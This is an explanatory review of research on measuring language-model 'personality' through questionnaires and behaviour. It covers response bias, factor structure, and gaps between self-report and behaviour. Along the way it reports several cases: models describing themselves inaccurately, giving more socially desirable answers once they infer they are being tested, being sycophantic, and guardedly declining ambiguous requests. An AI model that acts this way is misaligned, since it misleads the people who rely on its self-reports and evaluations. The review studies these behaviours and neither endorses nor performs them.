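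In a second experiment, the models answered the 60-item BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, while playing 100 personas, or characters, each described in a few sentences. In human data, the items sort into five clear groups, and items that describe the opposite of a trait load in the opposite direction. None of the models produced this pattern, although GPT-4 came closest.

Sühr and colleagues also used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure chosen in advance reproduces the data. They counted a fit of 0.95 or more as acceptable. The five-factor structure scored 0.53 on GPT-4's answers when the model saw each item separately, and 0.58 when it could see its earlier answers. But it scored only 0.71 on human answers to the 50-item questionnaire, so the structure failed this test for people too. The missing groups of items are therefore stronger evidence than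 the fit scores, though 100 personas is a small sample for analysing 60 items.

These problems were not apparent from alpha. GPT-4's average alpha was 0.90 or 0.92, depending on whether it had access to its earlier answers, compared with 0.87 for humans.

### Separating trait from response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, split each respondent's answers into a part that follows what the items say and a part that ignores it. They modelled the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

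*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the respondent's trait level, *b* the response bias and *ε* random error. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and -1 for a reverse item, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item.

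The trait moves the answers to these two items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. This makes it possible to estimate each from the average answers to the forward items (*F*) and the reverse items (*R*):

- trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2
- bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. Its average is 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0. An invented person with no bias shows why the reverse items are needed:

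| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Person | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

On a questionnaire with only forward items, both would score 4.2 and appear equally neurotic. With only reverse items, whose scores the researcher would flip, the model would get 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and appear calmer than average. Sühr and colleagues' measure of the tendency to agree is twice the bias, so GPT-4's 0.6 corresponds to a bias of 0.3 and the other two models' 1.5 to a bias of 0.75.

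Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, treating each as one respondent without a persona, and compared them with 20,993 people. Respondents' average answers to forward and reverse items will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from -0.69 to -0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

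The correlation *ρ* also gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias, which is (1 + *ρ*) / 2. For neuroticism, this is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 per cent in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 per cent in people. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the models' figures only to between 78 and 87 per cent.

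The 81 to 90 per cent is the share of the variation between models that is due to bias, not the share of any single answer. If all the models had nearly the same trait level, even a modest bias could account for most of that variation. Meyer and colleagues did find that models clustered near the midpoint of each trait.

### Reliability that comes from the bias

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks, comprising the five IPIP-NEO traits and 24 measures of risk-taking. The larger the share of reverse items, the less consistent the models' answers appeared, with a correlation of -0.95, compared with -0.41 for people. On measures with few or no reverse items, the models' alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative.

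Choice tasks had the same problem. In a task with pairs of lotteries, a model that keeps choosing option B because of its label or position will look risk-seeking if B is usually the riskier option. Recording choices instead of self-descriptions therefore does not remove response bias unless researchers also vary the labels and positions of the options.

The pattern held when Meyer and colleagues changed the order of the options, showed models their earlier answers, or read the probabilities a model assigned to each answer. Leaving out reverse items that contain a negation hardly changed the Big Five results, which suggests that models' often poor handling of negation is not the main reason they have trouble with reverse items.

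The cause of the bias remains unclear. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, whereas a general habit of pleasing users should push them all towards agreement.

Reverse items cannot detect every kind of distortion. A model that always gives the socially desirable answer will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I insult people", which the equation scores as high agreeableness. The equation's "trait" part includes anything that makes answers depend on an item's content, so even the 10 to 19 per cent that is not response bias may not reflect a trait.

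### One component across 45 questionnaires

If human inventories measured separate traits in language models, scores on unrelated questionnaires should not all rise and fall together across models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, empathy, values and well-being. They gave each model one score per questionnaire and looked for principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible.

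The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation, the second 12.0 per cent and the third 6.8 per cent. The first correlated at more than 0.50, positively or negatively, with 32 of the 45 questionnaires. The 47.1 per cent figure applies to the summary scores and leaves out whatever else each questionnaire measured, so the full set of answers may be less uniform.

Plisiecki and colleagues called this component the "Pinocchio dimension", because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models with high scores tended to agree more with statements about emotional distress and bodily symptoms. Two further tests supported this interpretation:

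- **Answering as a typical person.** The researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human. On some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, the models now disagreed with one another less than before. A score based on the items where disagreement had shrunk correlated at 0.86 with the first component. This suggests that the models had differed partly in what they would claim about themselves. But asking for a typical person may also push models towards the same conventional answers.
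- **Ratings of the items.** Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively. The association with social desirability was the stronger of the two.

The six properties together explained 22.1 per cent of the differences in how items related to the component. Some of the rest may come from response bias, since the interns did not rate whether an item was forward or reverse. But a simple tendency to agree would make all the items correlate positively with the component, and some, such as those about impulsivity and loneliness, correlated negatively.

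Two models from the same company could score far apart on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored -10.34, the lowest of the 50 models; the highest score was 8.05. A high score shows that a model tends to endorse statements describing experiences, not that it has them. A user who compared the two GPT models on an anxiety or empathy questionnaire might mainly be measuring this difference in endorsement.

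### Differences between 244 models

These failures may occur partly because many items make no sense for a language model. "I like to go to parties", for example, only applies to someone with a body and a social life. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examined five Big Five inventories for content validity, meaning that the items suit the subject and cover what the test is supposed to measure. The original items failed, but versions adapted for language models could pass.

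They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation within models. This makes the inventory a poor basis for choosing between two models, even if each model's average is accurate.

Four of the five dimensions also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A correlation of 0.92 means that one dimension accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in another, so separate scores add little. The adapted items had passed the content check, so unsuitable wording does not seem to be the main reason for the overlap.

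Social desirability may be part of the explanation. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning had shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. If models differ in how far they have shifted, scores on several desirable traits will rise together across models. *Beyond Persona Prompting* reports that models also give more desirable answers once they can infer that they are taking a personality test. A merged factor therefore need not mean that models have a single broad personality trait, just as the single general factor in the Tsimane' data does not settle how Tsimane' traits are organised.

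The finding that models hardly differ does not apply to every questionnaire or group of models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that 25 recent models' scores on the Big Five Inventory varied widely on every trait. For instance, Grok 4.20 scored high on neuroticism and Nova 2 Pro scored low on agreeableness. But wide variation in scores is not enough to show why models differ, and in the study by Meyer and colleagues the variation came mainly from response bias.

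*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect were generally higher than people's and varied less.

### How both sets of results can hold

Serapio-García and colleagues found Cronbach's alphas of up to 0.98 on the IPIP-NEO, while Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistency on balanced questionnaires, including the IPIP-NEO. Response bias cannot explain the high alphas, because the IPIP-NEO has roughly equal numbers of forward-scored and reverse-scored items. The difference is that the first study's respondents were 1,250 versions of one model, while the second study's were 56 different models without personas.

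An invented example shows how the same questionnaire can give opposite results in these two populations. Models A and B answer extraversion items on a scale from 1 to 5, first without a persona and then as an outgoing and a shy character:

| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no persona | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Model A, outgoing | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
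| Model A, shy | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Model B, no persona | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 | -0.3 |
| Model B, outgoing | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | -0.3 |
| Model B, shy | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | -0.3 |

When Model A's persona changes from outgoing to shy, its forward average falls and its reverse average rises, as they would in people. The questionnaire therefore distinguishes the personas, and a researcher who studied only those would conclude that it works. It does not distinguish the models themselves, because without personas Model A has higher averages than Model B on both kinds of item, and the whole difference between them is bias.

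*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. When models were given personas, the Big Five scales had average Cronbach's alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 across models, which matched those of people, but the scores hardly predicted what the models did.

Sühr and colleagues also used personas but did not find the five factors, so the choice of respondents does not explain everything. They tested different models and applied a stricter standard. Scores for extraversion on two questionnaires can agree closely even when many extraversion items also load on other factors. The exploratory analysis by Serapio-García and colleagues points to the same problem, since more than a quarter of the items did not load as expected even in their best models.

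When a model answers as an assigned persona, an inventory mainly measures how well the model keeps to the persona's description. Without a persona, differences in scores reflect response bias, social desirability and readiness to claim experiences, plus perhaps a small contribution from the intended traits. Neither use settles whether the concept of personality applies to language models at all. *LLMs Aren’t Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines that question using six defining characteristics of personality.

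### Do newer and stronger models escape the bias?

Stronger models have less response bias, but they have not escaped it. Among the 46 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues whose weights are public, which had from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, did better:

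| | Average size of the bias, ignoring direction |
|---|---|
| Models with public weights | 0.48 |
| Proprietary models | 0.23 |
| Average human profile | 0.09 |

The last row makes people look more consistent than they are because it averages many people's answers, so one person's tendency to agree cancels out another's tendency to disagree. On the IPIP-NEO, the proprietary models had about as much bias as the median individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. The best models are therefore close to the normal human range on personality items. Bias was larger on the risk measures, which may have fewer examples in the training data.

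The figure of 81 to 90 per cent also comes mostly from models with public weights, many of them small. Among the ten proprietary models, forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but less strongly. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, so we don't know how much of the difference between two leading models is bias.

Other studies from 2026 also give mixed results. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that rewording the instructions changed the scored answers of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini relatively little, but changed those of some other models more. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that current models can still lean heavily towards one answer on yes-or-no reasoning questions, with some favouring yes and others no.

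Newer models are not clearly better at imitating particular people either. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer 68 workplace items as those employees would. Across ten product lines, the newest release never clearly beat an earlier one, and in five lines it did clearly worse. The profiles contained facts such as age, job and length of service, which turned out to be poor predictors of how a person answers. A stronger model cannot recover information that its prompt lacks, so this result does not contradict the success of prompts that name the desired traits.

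Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items of an existing questionnaire as an easy way to reduce response bias. Nobody has tested this yet. At best, it would separate the trait from a preference for one end of the scale. It would not correct for social desirability or for differences in how readily models claim to have experiences.

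## Would a questionnaire written for language models do better?

Suppose a model describes itself as careful on a Big Five questionnaire and then takes large risks in a card game. The human dimensions may be the problem, because dispositions that go together in people may not go together in language models. Or the problem may be self-report, because a model's statements about itself, on any topic, may be a poor guide to its behaviour. A new questionnaire about the behaviour of language models would help in the first case but not in the second.

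A low correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour is also weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it looks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that, in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20.

### The gap with human questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. They then tested the same models on tasks adapted from psychology:

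| Behaviour | Task |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some bring rewards and others penalties |
| Implicit bias | Match the names of social groups with positive and negative words |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, half of them involving invented things, and state a level of confidence twice |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user has stated the opposite opinion |

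For most pairs of trait and task, research on people predicts the direction of the association. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. An association in the opposite direction could still help predict a model's behaviour, but the directions also varied between models and tasks. The largest models matched the human direction more often, but only Qwen-235B, at 82 per cent, was clearly above chance.

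Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, while sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

Card games and moral dilemmas are some way from ordinary use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, therefore looked at replies to 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums. Each query came with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, so a reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, and used the results to rank the five traits within each model. They did the same for ten values, such as benevolence and power, and compared these rankings with the ones from questionnaires:

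| Average rank correlation | Big Five | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire with shorter questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Longer questionnaire with replies | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Shorter questionnaire with replies | 0.11 | 0.28 |

A ranking of five traits is coarse, and the Big Five figures for single models ranged from -0.80 to 0.90. But human questionnaire scores predicted which replies people identified with, even among people whose data weren't used to link the replies to traits. The two methods therefore measure something in common in people, but very little in common in models.

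One reason is that models can tell what a questionnaire item measures. When Song and colleagues asked them to match questionnaire items and replies to traits and values, they did well on the items and very poorly on the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, replacing "is talkative", for instance, with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the five traits explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's item scores before the rewrite and 24 per cent after it. Random groupings would explain about 9 per cent. Some of the models' consistency therefore came from recognising the topic.

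The gap also remained when the statements matched the behaviour more closely. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reworded human questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one about recommending that users do so. They turned the statements into 2,262 realistic scenarios and asked 25 models for advice.

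They compared self-reports with advice only in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, to avoid cases with an obvious right answer. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the midpoint of the scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half the scenarios. The models' order on the self-reports also often failed to predict their order in the scenarios, which is stronger evidence because comparing ranks does not depend on where either midpoint lies.

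### Three hundred items about model behaviour

All these studies kept human traits. Juan Manuel Contreras tried to separate the two possible causes in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by keeping the self-report format and changing the content. The work had four steps:

1. **Choose topics.** Contreras took 12 tendencies from research on AI safety and evaluation, including excessive agreement with users, refusal of harmless requests and unrequested detail.
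2. **Write items.** Each tendency received 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios, which makes 300 items. About half of the statements described the opposite of the tendency. They all concerned behaviour, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".
3. **Collect answers.** Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.
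4. **Look for factors.** Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, using the first 15 rounds of answers, and kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one factor. The other 15 rounds served as a check.

The result was five factors:

| Factor | Statements | How a high-scoring model describes itself | Alpha | Congruence between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.98 |
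| Deference | 26 | Keeps to the request and withholds its own judgement | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Guardedness | 16 | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Boldness | 10 | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The congruence figures mainly show that the models repeat their answers, because both halves of the data come from the same 25 models. Similar figures for two groups of chimpanzees would be more impressive. Contreras also reran the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor in every run, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

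The number of factors is uncertain too. The standard comparison with random data suggested 19, many of them small and hard to interpret, and Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine. In a confirmatory analysis, the fit of the five-factor structure was 0.53, or 0.65 when statements could load on several factors, both below the planned minimum of 0.90. Twenty-five models are also very few for 240 statements. The study of wild Ugandan chimpanzees had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

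### Comparing the answers with behaviour

To observe the models' behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users. One asked when the Roman Empire fell, which gives a model the chance to add unrequested detail. In another, the user planned to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, which a deferential model might not challenge. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses.

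A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on five statements, one for each factor. For guardedness, the statement was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three judge models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the full set of responses on the same statements, but none of them scored models from its own developer. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

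| Factor | Self-report with people | Self-report with judges | People with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.18. The human raters agreed far more with the judges than with the self-reports, so the models differed in ways that observers could see.

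Noise in the ratings does not explain the correlation of -0.14 for guardedness. People agreed only modestly about individual responses, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.43. Averaging many ratings of each model helps, but the averages still had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62. If two measures have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the highest correlation they can be expected to show is √(*r*₁*r*₂). For guardedness, this is √(0.98 × 0.62) = 0.78. Dividing -0.14 by 0.78 to correct for unreliability gives -0.18.

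The models' self-descriptions fail most clearly on guardedness, because human ratings of this factor were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 2.0 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

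Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, which is 71 per cent of the maximum the ratings allowed (about 0.56). The confidence interval includes zero (-0.18 to 0.70), but when Contreras analysed the 20 prompts separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of them and averaged 0.22, which was statistically significant. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). It was more closely related to how often the model offered further help (0.35), which several of the questionnaire's statements mention.

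With only 25 models, the estimate for any single factor is imprecise. For example, the interval for boldness runs from -0.33 to 0.47. Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average across the five factors is therefore better evidence than the estimate for any one of them.

### Closer to the judges than to people

On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with ratings by judge models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that this scale worked.

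The judges and the self-reports may share something that people's ratings lack. If a single underlying quality produced all three measures, with loadings *a* for self-report, *b* for the judges and *c* for people, the correlations would be *ab* between self-report and judges, *bc* between judges and people, and *ac* between self-report and people. The product of the first two, *ab*²*c*, cannot exceed *ac*, because *b* is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and people should then be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was 0.18, but with 25 models a shortfall of this size could be due to chance.

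The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but would not have been after correcting for the five factors tested. Human ratings were also noisier, but adjusting for reliability raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. Controlling for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the responses did not weaken the link between self-reports and judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that models may have learned a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like and apply it both when describing themselves and when judging others.

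The judges were more obviously biased on verbosity. Their ratings of it correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges' ratings measured little besides length.

### Did the new questionnaire separate the two causes?

The questionnaire written for language models did better only in part. Its topics came from research on language models, but its five factors came from the models' answers, and their behaviour may group differently. This matters least for guardedness, because people and judges could tell the models apart on it. Guardedness therefore describes a visible difference in how models respond, though the models' self-reports did not match that difference.

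The scoring key shows a more serious problem. Contreras reverse-worded about half of the original statements, but all the statements kept within a factor are scored in the same direction. Agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements lowers a model's score. These include "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and a statement about following instructions exactly, so a model scores higher by rejecting both, although they are nearly opposite. Response bias may therefore have shaped the factors, as it shaped the scores on human inventories. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated the scales' consistency.

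The multiple-choice scenarios support the same conclusion. They covered the same 12 tendencies as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.07. If a model's ranking depends on the format, at least one of the formats is a poor guide to what the model does.

The prompts may also have made the gap between self-report and human ratings look wider than it is. A question about the Roman Empire, for example, gives a model little reason to be guarded. On the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation between the two was 0.35 instead of -0.14. But that figure comes from only a few ratings per model and was not statistically significant. On the four responsiveness prompts, the correlation was -0.42.

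The study is good evidence that new content alone does not make agree-or-disagree answers informative. It does not show whether models could describe their behaviour accurately if researchers asked in another way.

### Asking about one behaviour at a time

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by most of the same researchers as *The Personality Illusion*, instead asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The correlations below compare each model's answers with its own behaviour across 54 variations of the settings and prompts, so they show whether the two change together within a model, not whether self-reports can rank different models.

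| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | -0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | -0.59 | -0.66 |

For the first three behaviours, Big Five scores reached at most 0.07, even in the same conversation. Specific questions therefore did much better than broad traits, which supports the view that the human inventories were part of the problem.

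The advantage often disappeared when the questions and the task came in separate conversations. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. For sycophancy, the models' answers were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (0.59), but their behaviour was not (-0.02). Answering the questions apparently changed what the models did next. A developer who asks a model about sycophancy and tests it in the same conversation may therefore find that its answers match its behaviour, even if they don't match its behaviour with users, who never ask those questions.

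Implicit bias was stable, but a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was associated with more biased answers. These self-reports contained information, but a developer who took them at face value would have drawn the opposite of the correct conclusion.

### Animals could not fill in the form

Researchers who study animals have never been able to use self-report. King and Weiss had to find suitable dimensions and could add words to their questionnaire, but the scores at least came from people who had watched the animals.

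Those data also had faults, such as the apparent stereotypes in the capuchin ratings, but researchers could find such faults by comparing the ratings for each trait with behavioural records.

Self-reports are so easy to collect from language models that researchers have used them both to score models and to derive the dimensions themselves. Contreras's five factors passed the usual consistency checks before anyone compared them with behaviour, and better wording or a different number of factors would not have shown how the models behave. To find out how models' behaviour varies, researchers need to base the factor analysis on responses to users, where a model's guardedness shows in what it declines to do.

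## Which dimensions appear when models are described by what they do?

Many public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, now come with detailed records of language models working as agents. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 345,667 runs for traits instead of asking the models to describe themselves. The runs covered 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, research, dialogue and computer security.

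To compare models, Zhao and colleagues dropped very short runs and any model that had attempted only one kind of task. They kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses.

### From agent runs to 79 features

To describe actions, Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to extract up to three short quotations from each of the 947,383 steps. The model assigned each quotation to one of ten categories, such as planning, reasoning, retrieval and executing. They computed 211 features from these labels, including how often each category occurred, which categories occurred in the same step, and how often one category followed another.

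To describe wording, they removed computer code from the models' text and ran LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as negations and polite words. This gave another 107 features.

A model may write many plans only because its harness asks for them. Zhao and colleagues therefore modelled each feature of a run as

*y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *e*

where *μ* is a baseline, *α* the effect of the task, *β* the effect of the harness, *γ* the effect of the model and *e* whatever remains. They estimated *α* and *β* and subtracted them. Leaving *γ* out would cause trouble when one model accounts for most of the runs in a harness, because the model's own habits would then count as an effect of the harness and disappear in the subtraction.

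The 318 features then had to pass three filters:

| Filter | Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stable within a task | Averages from two random halves of a model's runs on a task agree, with a reliability of at least 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistent across tasks | Models' averages on one task correlate with those on another at 0.30 or more on average | 118 |
| Different between models | At least 10 per cent of the variation between runs comes from differences between models | 79 |

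These are close to the conditions for calling a disposition a trait, so the 79 features are good evidence that the trait concept applies to models working as agents. Wording features passed more often (48 of 107) than action features (31 of 211), but the comparison puts action features at a slight disadvantage because many of them involve categories that hardly ever occur.

The third filter is lenient. Differences between models account for 24 per cent of the variation in how much of a run consists of planning and 49 per cent in the use of "we". Both figures are far higher than the 3 per cent that Zierahn and colleagues found for an adapted Big Five inventory, but a single run is still a poor guide to the model that produced it.

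### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues ran separate factor analyses on the models' average scores for the action features and the wording features. A comparison with random data indicated two action factors, which explained 78 per cent of the variation, and four wording factors, which explained 71 per cent. They named the factors afterwards. The table gives the main loadings and two contrasting models for each factor, with scores in standard deviations from the average model:

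| Factor | Features and loadings | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Planning after evaluating (0.90), after reflecting (0.88) and after planning (0.85) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.98) | GPT-5.1 (-2.65) |
| Deliberate | Share of reasoning (0.95), reasoning after executing (0.92) | Kimi K2.7 Code (3.22) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (-1.53) |
| Talkative | Function words (0.95), articles (0.87), numbers (-0.83) | GPT-4o (3.17) | GPT-5 Codex (-1.86) |
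| Responsible | "Clout" (0.92), polite words (0.83), "we" (0.79), "I" (-0.62) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (4.33) | Qwen3.6 27B (-1.54) |
| Energetic | Curiosity words (0.86), verbs (0.77), "I" (0.62), conjunctions (-0.58) | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp (1.92) | GPT-5.6 Sol (-2.22) |
| Absolutist | Negations (0.89), all-or-none words (0.74) | Gemini 3 Pro (4.18) | GPT-5.6 Sol (-1.85) |

A planful model writes down what it will do next at almost every step. GPT-5.1, by contrast, planned once at the start of a software-building task and then ran long batches of commands. A deliberate model analyses what it has just observed before it acts, while a model that scores low on deliberateness moves quickly from one tool to the next.

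The talkative factor separates full sentences from terse notes with many numbers and technical terms. A responsible model writes as if working with the reader, using words such as "we" and "please". An energetic model narrates its own checking with phrases such as "let me check". An absolutist model often uses words such as "not", "never" and "always".

To test whether the factors depended on any one kind of task, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. The two action factors reappeared every time with a congruence of at least 0.97. The first three wording factors were also stable, with average congruences of 0.93 to 0.97. The absolutist factor was less stable. Its congruence fell to 0.61 when software engineering tasks were left out, and it had no counterpart when dialogue tasks were left out.

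Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, once with a date in its name and once without. If both entries are the same model, they provide an unplanned second test, because their scores should be close. On five factors they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, less than the roughly 1.1 expected between two models picked at random, but on the absolutist factor they differ by 3.0. The two entries may come from different tasks or settings, but a trait score should not depend so heavily on those.

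### What the action factors measure

The two action factors are narrower than their names suggest. Twenty of the 31 action features measure planning or reasoning directly, and many of them are nearly the same measurement. Suppose model A plans in 90 per cent of its steps and model B in 20 per cent, whatever the previous step contained. The rates of planning after evaluating, after reflecting and after deciding will then all be 90 per cent for model A and 20 per cent for model B. These three features contain the same information, so they will correlate strongly and factor analysis will group them together. A high loading for "planning after evaluating" is therefore weak evidence that evaluation prompts a model to plan.

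The categories also came from people. Zhao and colleagues took them from a list called Act·ONOMY, which Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers and an existing theoretical framework. Among the categories are planning, which means deciding what to do next, and reasoning, which means working on information the agent already has. Uher's bottom-up method for animals also started from published descriptions, but she preferred work by biologists with no interest in personality. Act·ONOMY reflects what AI researchers thought worth describing, so it has no separate category for a behaviour they overlooked.

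GPT-OSS-120B did not apply the categories very accurately either. A person labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and their agreement with the model was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the categories behind the two factors. The model labelled 22 steps as involving planning, compared with the person's 11. It labelled none as involving memory, while the person labelled 13 that way, such as updating a to-do list. Two of the taxonomy's makers had reached 0.87 in an earlier test, but they were labelling sentences from papers, which are easier to classify than text from an agent at work.

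Consistent labelling errors would not cancel out over so many steps, as random errors largely would. If GPT-OSS-120B labels full sentences as reasoning more readily than terse notes, models that write full sentences will look more deliberate. The published scores fit this explanation, since deliberate and talkative correlate at about 0.6 across 78 models. Most of that correlation comes from six older models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama, that score high on both. Those models may also have analysed more, and separating the two explanations would require labelling the same steps rewritten in a different style.

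The action factors may also come from the harness. About half of the sampled runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose standard harness is Terminus-2. According to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Terminus-2 requires every reply to contain an "analysis" field and a "plan" field. These fields correspond closely to the two action factors.

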